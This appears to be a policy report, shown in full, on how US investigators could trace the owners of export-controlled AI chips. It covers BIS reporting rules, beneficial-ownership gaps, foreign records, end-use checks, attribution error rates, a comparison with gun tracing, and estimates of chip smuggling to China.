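The government could also ask about domestic purchases under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from American companies about industries that matter to national defense. BIS conducts mandatory surveys under the act, and in early 2024 it began asking companies where they got older types of chips. BIS could use a similar survey to ask Nvidia, server makers and distributors who their American customers are and how much each one bought.

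Such a survey would give the government its first broad list of domestic buyers. But BIS normally uses these surveys to study industries, so it would have to decide whether to use confidential answers to look for individual owners. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

In September 2024, BIS proposed under the same act that American companies report every quarter on the most powerful AI models they were developing and the largest computing clusters they owned or planned to acquire. The proposal followed an order by President Biden that set the threshold for a cluster at 10²⁰ operations per second. By the figures Scher and colleagues use, that is about 50,000 H100s at full speed, or 3,000 times the limit in their draft treaty. The reports would mainly have covered companies whose holdings Epoch AI can already estimate.

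The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked BIS to go much further. Its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) proposed a registry of large clusters that would list the individual chips. Chipmakers would report large purchases, with KYC information about the buyer, and data centers would report the type and number of their chips. The institute also suggested that a threshold of 10¹⁹ operations, or about 5,000 H100s, might be more appropriate.

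The reports from chipmakers would have helped most in tracing owners, because they would have covered sales between American companies. But the Future of Life Institute did not define a large purchase, and even its lower threshold for clusters would miss anyone with only a few servers. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

A new statute would be the safest basis for a permanent reporting duty. Congress could state that the duty covers domestic sales, so sellers could not argue that BIS was applying an export law beyond its scope. Businesses must already report cash payments above $10,000, which shows that Congress can make ordinary businesses report their customers to the government. A statute could also limit who may see buyers' names and how long the government keeps them, two protections that *Miller* does not provide.

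### Who owns the American buyer?

Even a complete list of buyers would contain many companies whose owners the government does not know. US states usually register companies without asking who ultimately owns them. Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The requirement took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States, so that it applied only to foreign companies that register to do business in a state.

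The exemption covers the cases where the database would have helped most. If a technology group in Shenzhen sets up a new company in Delaware to buy servers, that company does not have to report its owner, whereas an existing Hong Kong company that the group registers in Delaware does. Anyone who wants to hide can therefore form a new US company, which is also the more natural way to create a straw purchaser for chips.

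The lost ownership reports would have been of limited use. Companies would have reported their own owners, so a smuggler could have lied or named a friend. Many larger companies never had to report. The database was also closed to researchers, so it would not have helped the journalists who investigated Megaspeed. But a false report would itself have been a crime, and prosecutors could have charged it without proving where any chips went.

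In the Florida case, a search under the old rule should have linked Janford Realtor to Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li within minutes. Under the current rule, investigators would probably have to ask the company's bank, which may have recorded its owners when it opened the account. They would first need to know which bank the company uses. If the seller cannot tell them, they would need enough evidence of money laundering to ask FinCEN.

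## What happens when the buyer and the records are abroad?

When a chip changes hands abroad, most of the evidence is in the files of foreign resellers, banks and customs services, which an American subpoena may not reach. Sometimes there is no American record of the shipment at all, because exporters file only for goods that leave the United States. A server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia produces customs declarations in those two places but no American export filing. American law still covers that server, but it is hard to apply to people and records in other countries.

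### A law that follows the goods

The EAR apply to the item itself, so a chip that leaves the United States stays under the rules wherever it goes and however many times it is resold. Avellar and Grunewald quote US agencies as saying that "the law follows the goods." The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which include nearly all the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. A Singapore company that sells H100s to a Hong Kong company therefore needs an American license, even if neither the chips nor the companies have ever been in the United States.

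BIS usually exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts by value. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule on data centers with Chinese customers has no such exemption, so a foreign server maker can't avoid the rule by building the chips into its own machines.

### What the United States can do to a foreign reseller

BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. In the invented Sorrel case, the Singapore reseller sold 56 servers for $16.8 million, so its fine could reach $33.6 million. Collecting the fine would be harder, because courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties. A reseller with no American bank account or property could ignore it.

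*FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of BIS, lists the agency's landmark settlements, including $252 million from Applied Materials, $95 million from Cadence and $36 million in a case involving the German company Bosch. All three companies have large businesses in the United States, unlike a small trading company in Johor, which may no longer exist by the time BIS is ready to fine it. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on Russia and Belarus.

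Cutting off a company's supply is quicker and needs no help from a foreign court. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Being listed is a severe threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but it hardly matters to a shell company set up for one order, because the owners can register another company or, while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, use a subsidiary.

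Prosecutors can also ask a foreign government to extradite a suspect, but the conduct must normally be a crime in both countries. Sending a chip to China without an American license is not itself a crime in most places, so prosecutors do better to allege fraud or forgery, which are crimes nearly everywhere, as Singapore did in its own case over servers. The United States has extradition treaties with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but none with China or Taiwan, and it suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. A suspect in Shenzhen is therefore out of reach of American courts unless he travels to the United States or to a country that will extradite him.

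### How investigators get foreign records

The fastest way to get records held abroad is to ask the buyer for them. A buyer that wants more chips has a reason to cooperate, and Megaspeed says it did. But a buyer with something to hide will be selective about which records it shows.

Customs services can also ask each other for documents. The United States has mutual assistance agreements with dozens of them, and American officials can use these to find out whether a shipment arrived and who collected it. The other country can usually refuse if it thinks answering would harm its sovereignty or security.

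To get bank statements or seized phones from abroad, American prosecutors normally need mutual legal assistance, in which the foreign government uses its own legal powers to collect evidence for their criminal case. They send the request to a central office in that country, which passes it to local prosecutors or a court. An answer can take many months, and BIS can't use this route for a routine check on a buyer.

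The United States has more direct power over foreign banks, because most of them need accounts at American banks to handle dollar payments. Since 2021, a federal law has let the Justice and Treasury Departments subpoena a foreign bank with such an account for any customer's records, including those kept abroad. If the foreign bank refuses, the departments can make the American bank close the account. Even before that law, in 2019, a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against each of three Chinese banks that withheld records about a Hong Kong company suspected of working for North Korea.

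In the Sorrel case, this power could let investigators follow the $22 million from Wan Kiu back through its bank in Hong Kong. It is probably the best tool for finding out who paid when the records are abroad.

### End-use checks

BIS sends officials to check whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. These end-use checks can take place before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. The official rates the result as favorable, unfavorable (there are signs of a violation) or unverified. An unverified result means the official couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or wasn't at its address.

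BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, covering all kinds of controlled goods. Only 54 took place before shipment. Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of all the checks. BIS had 11 of these officers in 2025, the same number as in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so each did almost three checks a week on average. That leaves little time to test whether a rack of servers is real. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

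The inspector general published results for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavorable | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | 94 | 14% |

These figures don't measure how common diversion is, because BIS picks shipments that look risky, and they provide little information about AI chips. Almost 20 percent of the checks were not favorable, but most of those were unverified, so BIS learned that something might be wrong but not who had the goods. BIS cited the share that were not favorable as evidence that its checks were effective.

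BIS also chose its targets haphazardly. Eight specialists searched millions of shipping records, largely by hand and with spreadsheets. Most did not know about or use the agency's targeting guidelines. One looked at shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years.

BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $235 million, $44 million more than the year before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Kessler told Congress in July that $122 million of this was for enforcement and that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas. The administration wants $301 million for enforcement and 65 officials overseas in fiscal year 2027. The committee's bill, summarized in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would give BIS $414.2 million in total, less than the $450 million the administration requested.

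More officers could make more visits, but only to places that BIS knows about. Avellar and Grunewald point to international nuclear inspectors, who relied heavily on visits to facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s. An officer who visits a Malaysian data center can likewise learn that 16 servers are missing without learning where they are.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

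Many chip buyers have billing addresses in Singapore but receive their chips elsewhere. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2025 attributes about 18 percent of its revenue to customers with billing addresses there, but less than 2 percent to goods Nvidia shipped there. Singapore's banks and company register may therefore have good records of a purchase while its customs service has no record of the chips.

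Singapore requires permits to export certain strategic goods or move them through its territory. Its control list follows international agreements, which do not include the American limits on AI chips. A shipment of H100s from Singapore to China can therefore break American law without breaking Singapore's, unless somebody lies to a supplier or on a customs form. Singapore's government has long held that it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

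Singapore became more accommodating in November 2026, when the United States announced a license requirement for most chip sales there. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does "not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent" foreign laws. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that the two governments will discuss "trusted access" to American technology. These offers are promising, but they do not yet oblige Singapore to share customs or bank records.

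On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or suspect that an item outside the country's control list will be misused. The permits give Malaysian officials a record of chips that leave lawfully. The requirement also makes secret re-export a Malaysian offense, so local police can investigate it and an extradition request is more likely to succeed.

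The permit does not cover a sale between two companies inside Malaysia, and a smuggler who labels servers as computer parts won't apply for one. It would not have covered the 16 servers in the Sorrel case either, because they never entered Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Little public evidence shows how much information Malaysia has since passed on.

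Taiwan may have the most useful customs records, because TSMC makes most high-end chips there and Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers. Exporters need permits for strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to its list of restricted customers. Like the American Entity List, this list would not include a new trading company in a third country.

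Taiwan can use its records in its own courts, as it did in the Keelung case over 130 servers. It can also share evidence with American prosecutors. Taiwan and the United States have no formal diplomatic relations, but their representative offices signed an agreement on legal assistance in 2002.

### China

Under a 2004 understanding, American officials must arrange visits to companies in China through the Ministry of Commerce, so a company can expect notice. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries also limit BIS investigations there. If a company bought smuggled chips, BIS may not know to visit it, because no license names it.

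BIS carried out 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, about one for every 10,000 American exports. That ratio understates coverage, since most exports are harmless or outside BIS's authority. The agency's handling of the checks is a more serious problem. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers 642 checks from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Ninety-nine were still open, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned this from the auditors. In 13 cases, specialists had failed to add Chinese parties with bad check results to a watch list.

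The threat of trade restrictions may have improved access. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with the company harder. After another 60 days, BIS could add the company to the Entity List. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year. China also lifted its COVID restrictions during that time, so the policy may explain only part of the increase.

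Getting documents from a Chinese company is no easier for BIS than visiting it. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids companies and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. In serious cases, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the company can lose its business license. The ban covers ordinary invoices and lists of serial numbers as well as state secrets, so even a Chinese company that bought its chips lawfully risks these penalties if it answers a letter from BIS without approval.

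These obstacles also weaken the conditions on H200 licenses. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that a buyer can redirect chips after import. BIS has few ways to check whether the buyer kept the promises recorded in the license file.

Hong Kong has its own legal system, and the Data Security Law does not apply there. Its company register is open to the public, and the investigator in the Sorrel case used it to find Wan Kiu's shareholder. But Hong Kong suspended its legal assistance agreement with the United States in 2020, so American prosecutors no longer have their usual way of getting bank records from there.

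### The European Union

European privacy law mostly protects the people behind a company. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A company may still send the data if it has another legal ground under the GDPR, but a demand from BIS is not enough by itself.

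The GDPR does not protect information about companies as such. A German reseller could normally tell BIS which company bought its servers, how many it bought and their serial numbers. But the reseller would need a legal ground to add the names of the contact person, directors and owners, which investigators rely on to connect a shell company to whoever controls it.

Ownership records have also become harder for the public to see. A 2018 EU directive gave everyone access to registers of beneficial owners. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision in a case over Luxembourg's register. The court held that opening the registers to everyone seriously interfered with the owners' privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then closed their registers to the public.

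The court accepted that journalists and civil-society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive gave them a right of access, which EU countries had to implement by July 10, 2026. The right also covers academic researchers, foreign anti-money-laundering authorities, and companies checking potential business partners. A chip seller could therefore look up a new European customer, but it would probably have to show a concern about money laundering or a related crime, since breaking American export rules is not in itself a crime in Europe. European authorities still have full access, so American investigators who go through them may learn more about a company in Luxembourg than they could easily learn about one in Delaware.

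### The dispute over sovereignty

Foreign governments have disputed the reach of American export law for decades. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not claim authority over whoever held them abroad. Britain and France told their companies to honor their contracts, and the administration withdrew the measures within months.

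Another objection to tracing chips is commercial secrecy. A list of chips and their owners would show an American agency how much computing power each foreign company has, and perhaps who its customers are. Some of those companies compete with American ones. The November 2026 rule adds to the grievance, because a Malaysian cloud company now needs a license for its chips, while an American rival in the same city needs only a report from the seller.

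Defenders of tracing can reply that nobody has a right to buy an American chip. The seller can make disclosure a term of the sale, BIS can make it a condition of the license, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can decline. Approved foreign data centers already send BIS their inventories on this basis. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal to recall randomly chosen chips could work the same way. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chosen chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office, so no American official would have to enter the data center.

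The buyer's consent is meaningful when a large cloud company negotiates its own purchase, but less so when the buyer has few other suppliers. The United States is also pressuring governments, and a government that shares records under threat has not freely agreed to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" of the November rule may face import restrictions or further license requirements.

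The strategy could also undermine itself. Tang and Tran warn that closer monitoring raises other countries' fears of espionage and encourages them to build their own computing power. Countries that succeed have less reason to accept American terms.

Conditions also bind only those who accept them. A university in Thailand that bought used A100s from a liquidator, for example, has made no commitment to the United States. BIS could threaten to cut off its future supply, but if the university doesn't plan to buy more American chips, investigators would need its voluntary cooperation or help from the Thai authorities.

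## How accurate is the attribution?

Most of the evidence about accuracy is indirect. The most direct test would give investigators only the records for chips whose owners the testers already know, then count how often the investigators name the right owner. Avellar and Grunewald did not run such a test. They relied on judgment to rate know-your-customer checks as medium in effectiveness and document checks as low. Grunewald and Fist estimate how many chips smugglers moved, but not who has them. The guilty pleas of Hsu and Sun confirm parts of two attributions, but prosecutors pick cases they expect to win, so we can learn little from the pleas about how often a weaker attribution would be wrong.

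If investigators named the right owner for 80 percent of chips, a test on a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points. It would be harder to find chips whose owners are known but not easy to trace. Testing on chips in the foreign data centers that BIS approves in advance would overstate the method's accuracy, because those data centers already report their inventories. BIS would learn more if undercover buyers acquired servers through shell companies and investigators unaware of the exercise then tried to identify the owner.

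### Coverage, false matches and missed matches

Coverage is the share of chips matched to an owner in the records, whether or not the match is correct. A false match links a chip to the wrong owner. A missed match is a failure to link a chip to its actual owner. Suppose 900 of 1,000 chips are matched to an owner, which makes coverage 90 percent. One technology group owns 100 of the 1,000 chips. The records list 70 chips under its name, but only 60 of them belong to it, so the other ten are false matches. The group's remaining 40 chips are missed matches, some listed under other names and some under none.

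A prosecutor would worry most about the ten, because the group could be charged over chips it never had, while the parties to a treaty would worry most about the 40.

Accuracy also depends on what the investigator wants to know. In the invented Sorrel case, the records contain an answer to each question for all 128 servers, but some answers are much more reliable than others.

| Question | Answer in the records | What could be wrong |
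|---|---|---|
| First buyer | Sorrel, for all 128 | Little, if both resellers' invoices are genuine |
| Present owner | Sorrel, for all 128 | Sorrel may have sold some, including the 16 sent to Hong Kong |
| Beneficial owner | The Shenzhen company, for all 128 | Any servers that Sorrel sold may now have a different ultimate owner |
| Location | Malaysia for 112, Hong Kong for 16 | The data center used only enough power to run about 23 at full load |

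### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

An accurate record can still mislead, for example when someone takes a billing address for a chip's destination. In fiscal year 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, to addresses in Singapore, but shipments there made up less than 2 percent. According to Nvidia's annual report, customers use Singapore to "centralize invoicing" and the products are "almost always shipped elsewhere." TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) cites a Singaporean minister, Tan See Leng, who put physical deliveries at under 1 percent.

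The 18 percent figure measures what Nvidia invoiced to Singapore, and most of those goods never went there. Even specialists such as Grunewald and Fist have misread it as Nvidia's exports to Singapore. They argue that a reasonable share of the chips must have been bound for China, because the region was unlikely to need so many when only about 300 AI companies had started up in all of Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2024. Some of the goods may still have reached China by another route, but the billing figure is not evidence that they did.

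Nvidia has since changed its method. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which the company believes is more representative, and recalculates earlier years' figures the same way. The table shows fiscal 2025 sales under both methods.

| Region | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
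| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Under the new method, any customers with headquarters in Singapore must be in the $4.4 billion in the last row. At least $19.3 billion of the sales billed in Singapore therefore went to companies with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China. The total for China rises by almost half, but this isn't evidence of smuggling, because the figures include all of Nvidia's products, and Chinese companies could lawfully buy gaming cards and a weaker AI chip, the H20, that year.

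Caro writes that Nvidia's old method of reporting revenue by geography "followed the invoice, not the chip." The new method doesn't track the chips either, because many of Nvidia's Taiwanese customers build servers for others. Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese companies in fiscal 2026.

Nvidia has the best sales records in the industry and knows whom it invoiced, but for part of its sales it has to estimate who the real customer was. It bases its estimates of sales to indirect customers, who buy through other companies, on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and cautions that the true amounts may differ.

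### An illustration with four hand-overs

Suppose a chip changes hands four times, going from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally a user. If companies record each hand-over correctly 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain will be correct about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). To get 95 percent of chains right, they would have to record each hand-over correctly 98.7 percent of the time.

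Errors probably aren't independent. The share of correct chains would be 95 percent if all the errors affected the same 5 percent of chips, and 80 percent if no chip had more than one error. A careless reseller is likely to make many mistakes on the same orders, so in honest trade the share may be somewhat higher than the 81 percent expected from independent errors. Smugglers falsify records on purpose, so the chance of a correct chain for their chips may be close to zero. An average of 81 percent would therefore be a poor estimate for the chips that investigators most want to find.

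When a chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer each record it. If their records disagree, the investigator can see the problem and ask both of them about it. The chip then has a gap in its history but no false owner. A shell company is more dangerous because its name appears on both the seller's invoice and the buyer's purchase record, so the chain looks complete and the investigator has no obvious reason to question it.

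A correct chain can also be out of date. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a cryptographic check on chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators in recent smuggling cases used shipping and payment records to reconstruct the route months or years later. By then, whoever received the chips could have sold them again.

### The comparison with guns

American investigators have much more experience tracing guns. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) runs a national tracing center for police. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, manufacturers must mark each gun with a serial number, and licensed dealers must record who they got it from and who they sold it to. ATF follows these records from the factory or importer to the first retail purchaser. It may also identify a later purchaser if the gun passed through a dealer again.

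ATF identified a purchaser for 79.8 percent of the 515,121 guns that American police recovered in 2023 and submitted for tracing, up from 74.7 percent in 2017, according to its *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) gives the reasons traces failed between 2017 and 2021, when 77 percent succeeded. Most of those reasons have a close equivalent for chips.

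| Why the trace named no purchaser | Share of all requests | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Police gave incomplete or invalid details of the gun | 7.2% | An inspector miscopies a serial number |
| The dealer's record was missing | 5.0% | A reseller has lost its invoice |
| The gun was too old | 3.4% | The seller lawfully destroyed its file after five years |
| The serial number was incomplete or someone had removed it | 2.5% | Someone has peeled off the sticker |
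| The trace led to a government body or the military | 1.3% | The first buyer was a public agency, which would still identify an owner |
| Other reasons | 3.4% | Various |

Attestation could prevent some of the failures caused by bad or missing serial numbers, if the chip still runs. It would not help with missing invoices, and a chip reseller's invoices may disappear when the business closes. Gun tracing has an advantage here because dealers who go out of business must send their records to the government within 30 days. ATF used such records to complete 46 percent of the traces that police requested in 2022 and 2023.

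These success rates measure how often a trace names the first or last known purchaser, so a trace that ends with a straw purchaser still counts as a success. Traces lead to the person who actually had the gun much less often. Of the 824,823 guns traced to a purchaser in 2022 and 2023, ATF found that 12.8 percent were with the purchaser and 55.8 percent were with somebody else. For the other 31.4 percent, the possessor was unknown. Even excluding those unknown cases, the purchaser had the gun in fewer than one case in five.

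Chip sales records are probably a better guide to the present owner than gun sales records are. Police recover many traced guns because of a crime, and a gun is cheap and easy to pass on. An AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and needs a suitable building, so most lawful buyers probably keep theirs for years. Traced guns also aren't a representative sample of crime guns, since police decide which ones to submit. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* warns that police don't trace every gun used in a crime, and that some of the guns they do trace were never used in one. Traced guns are most comparable to diverted chips, which have changed hands at least once without the seller's records showing it.

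The comparison with guns is less encouraging when it comes to naming the first buyer. American gun dealers have to record the serial number of every gun they sell, including in domestic sales, yet traces still fail to identify the first buyer about a fifth of the time. Chip sellers have no general duty to record serial numbers. Nvidia can surely identify the buyer more than 80 percent of the time for servers it sells to the largest cloud companies, but the rate could easily be lower for small purchases through a reseller.

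False matches are a problem in gun tracing too. ATF notes that police can mistake counterfeit or duplicate markings on homemade guns for real serial numbers, and may then follow false leads. H100s can't be made at home, but the replica servers in the Super Micro case show that a copied sticker is enough to cause a false match.

Tracing can still be useful when the purchaser is not the final owner. In a fact sheet defending its tracing center, ATF (2026) describes a Georgia case that began when a dealer reported young men buying guns in bulk for cash. Traces led investigators to more dealers and straw purchasers, and then to an organization smuggling guns to Mexican cartels. Prosecutors charged nine people. ATF reports that roughly 75 percent of the more than 600,000 trace requests it receives each year produce a lead that police can use, but it doesn't explain how it decides which leads count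 as usable.

### How many chips did smugglers move in 2024?

Researchers have to estimate how many chips have ended up with owners missing from the sales records. The best-documented estimate for 2024 is by Grunewald and Fist, who modeled two routes into China. In the first, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in other countries and send them to vendors in China. In the second, real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. They buy many chips directly from server makers or chip companies and send some of them on to China.

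| Route | Input | Range in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Vendors selling restricted chips in China | 38 to 150 |
| Shell companies | Chips per vendor each month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Cloud companies | Companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 |
| Cloud companies | Chips each front buys in a year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Cloud companies | Share of those chips diverted | 40 to 99 percent |

Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each input from its range and calculates the total, giving a spread of possible results. They gave a 75 percent chance that only the first route was in major use, a 20 percent chance that both were, and a 5 percent chance that their whole approach was wrong. The median result was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

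The number of vendors has the strongest evidence behind it. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist then searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who gave their stock, server sellers reported an average of about 1,200 chips and card sellers about 400. If those averages held for all the listings, the total stock in December 2024 would have been roughly 100,000 chips. But many sellers gave no figure, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers could have been advertising the same chips. The largest deals would probably not appear on these sites.

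The result depends far more on monthly sales per vendor than on the number of vendors, and the evidence for monthly sales is weaker. The highest estimate of sales per vendor is almost 60 times the lowest, compared with a fourfold range for the number of vendors. Press reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor a year, which is the bottom of the range. At that rate, 70 vendors would sell 14,000 chips, a tenth of the median estimate. Grunewald and Fist had reason to assume more, because reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. But nobody knows how common such deals were, so the median depends heavily on their judgment about the largest sellers.

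They call the result an extrapolation from reported cases, and they expect the model to understate the difficulty of smuggling because it focuses on how smugglers could succeed. In October 2023, their median estimate for 2024 was 12,500 smuggled chips, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median is 11 times higher. Their misreading of the Singapore figure weakens their general case that smuggling was widespread, but the model did not use that figure.

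Newer figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. *5G CATS* cites a report that about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At $35,000 a chip, the approximate price in the Lui case, that is about 29,000 chips, or 114,000 a year at that pace. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. This estimate covers a longer period and counts a newer chip as several H100s, so it doesn't contradict the estimate for 2024.

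All three figures make it hard to believe that smuggling was trivial. But a model's chip count doesn't include serial numbers or owners' names, so even with a perfect estimate, investigators would know only how many chips they were missing, not who owned them.

### An illustration with 10,000 buyers

Investigators could look for the missing chips by screening all buyers for warning signs. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 buyers divert chips, and the screen catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other buyers.

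| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other buyers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged buyers, about 15 percent, are diverters. The screen is fairly accurate for any one buyer, but honest buyers outnumber diverters 99 to 1, so even a low error rate among the honest buyers produces most of the flags. Visiting each flagged buyer once would take almost a third as many end-use checks as BIS completed in fiscal year 2025.

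A second check on the 585 flagged buyers would help. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave 81 diverters and about 25 honest buyers, so about three-quarters of the remaining suspects would be diverters. But 19 diverters would now escape instead of ten. The second check also has to use different evidence. If the first flagged companies that were new and had no proper office, another search of the company register would mostly flag the same honest start-ups. An electricity bill or a bank record would be more useful.

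The results also depend on whom investigators screen. If 10 percent of the buyers were diverters, the original screen would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag 450 others. BIS therefore has good reason to concentrate on risky routes and resellers. But no one knows what share of buyers divert chips. The smuggling estimates don't provide it, because 140,000 chips could have passed through a few large fronts or hundreds of small shell companies.

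### The harm from a false match, and how to correct it

A false match can get an honest buyer's order canceled, its bank account closed or its name put on a government list. A start-up that has promised computing power to customers might not survive a delay of several months. It may never learn the cause, because banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report.

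These mistakes are more likely to affect some people than others. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters, so a search for a director called Li Wei may match several unrelated people. A new company with a Chinese-born founder and a rented virtual office could be flagged on its name, age and address together, though none of these is evidence of smuggling. Checking the original characters and a date of birth would clear many of these people quickly.

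False matches also hurt enforcement. If investigators attribute diverted chips to the wrong company, they may stop looking for the real owner. Under a treaty, one government could accuse another of hiding chips because a database had merged the records of two companies with similar names.

How a company can challenge a decision depends on who made it. A company on BIS's Entity List can ask a committee of several government departments to remove it. The committee can add a company by majority vote, but every department must agree to remove one. Going to court is also hard, because BIS is exempt from the usual process for challenging an agency. The Unverified List is easier to leave, since BIS can remove a company once it confirms the company is genuine.

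A private seller can turn down an order without giving a reason, and the buyer generally has nobody to appeal to. In the European Union, individuals have a right to get inaccurate personal data about them corrected. A director could use this right to fix a mistaken link to a sanctioned person, but the company could not use it to correct information about itself.

The simplest protection is to treat a match as a reason to ask questions, as BIS already tells sellers to do with red flags. The 495 honest buyers in the illustration would then have to produce a lease, a bank statement or an attestation result, but most would still get their servers. Investigators should also record the source and date of every link between two companies, so that if one proves wrong, they can undo everything that followed from it and tell the sellers and banks that received the result.

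Asking questions before inspecting can give a guilty buyer time to hide what it did. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used the time before an inspection to prepare fake servers. If the goods have not yet shipped, the seller can hold them while it waits for answers. If the chips are already in use, investigators may need to inspect first and explain afterward.

None of these procedures would correct a missed match. A company wrongly linked to chips has reason to complain, but the real owner benefits from the error and will not report it. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a database is accurate. BIS would have to trace a random sample of chips itself to find out how many owners it was missing.

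## Would mandatory reporting or a chip registry work better?

A reporting rule would let BIS record each change of owner when it happens, so investigators would not have to reconstruct it years later from invoices that may be gone. It would make honest owners much easier to identify. But a smuggler could file a false report or none at all, so a registry would help find diverted chips only if someone regularly checked it against the physical chips.

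### From a treaty idea to draft regulations

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a directory of chip owners to help governments check each other's compliance with rules on training large AI models. Inspectors can't check compliance if a company has chips they don't know about. A group of governments would monitor the world's advanced chip factories, which then numbered fewer than two dozen, and follow the unfinished chips through cutting and packaging. If any disappeared, the last holder would be responsible. The directory would list each finished chip's ID under its owner's name and be updated whenever the owner resold or damaged the chip. Inspectors would test the directory by picking chips at random and asking to see them.

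Shortly before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis examined a chip registry that the United States could start alone. Manufacturers would register each chip, which looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market. Owners would then report transfers, which would be much harder to enforce between two foreign companies. A registry for a treaty would need to include, in addition to Nvidia and AMD, companies such as Google that design chips for their own data centers.

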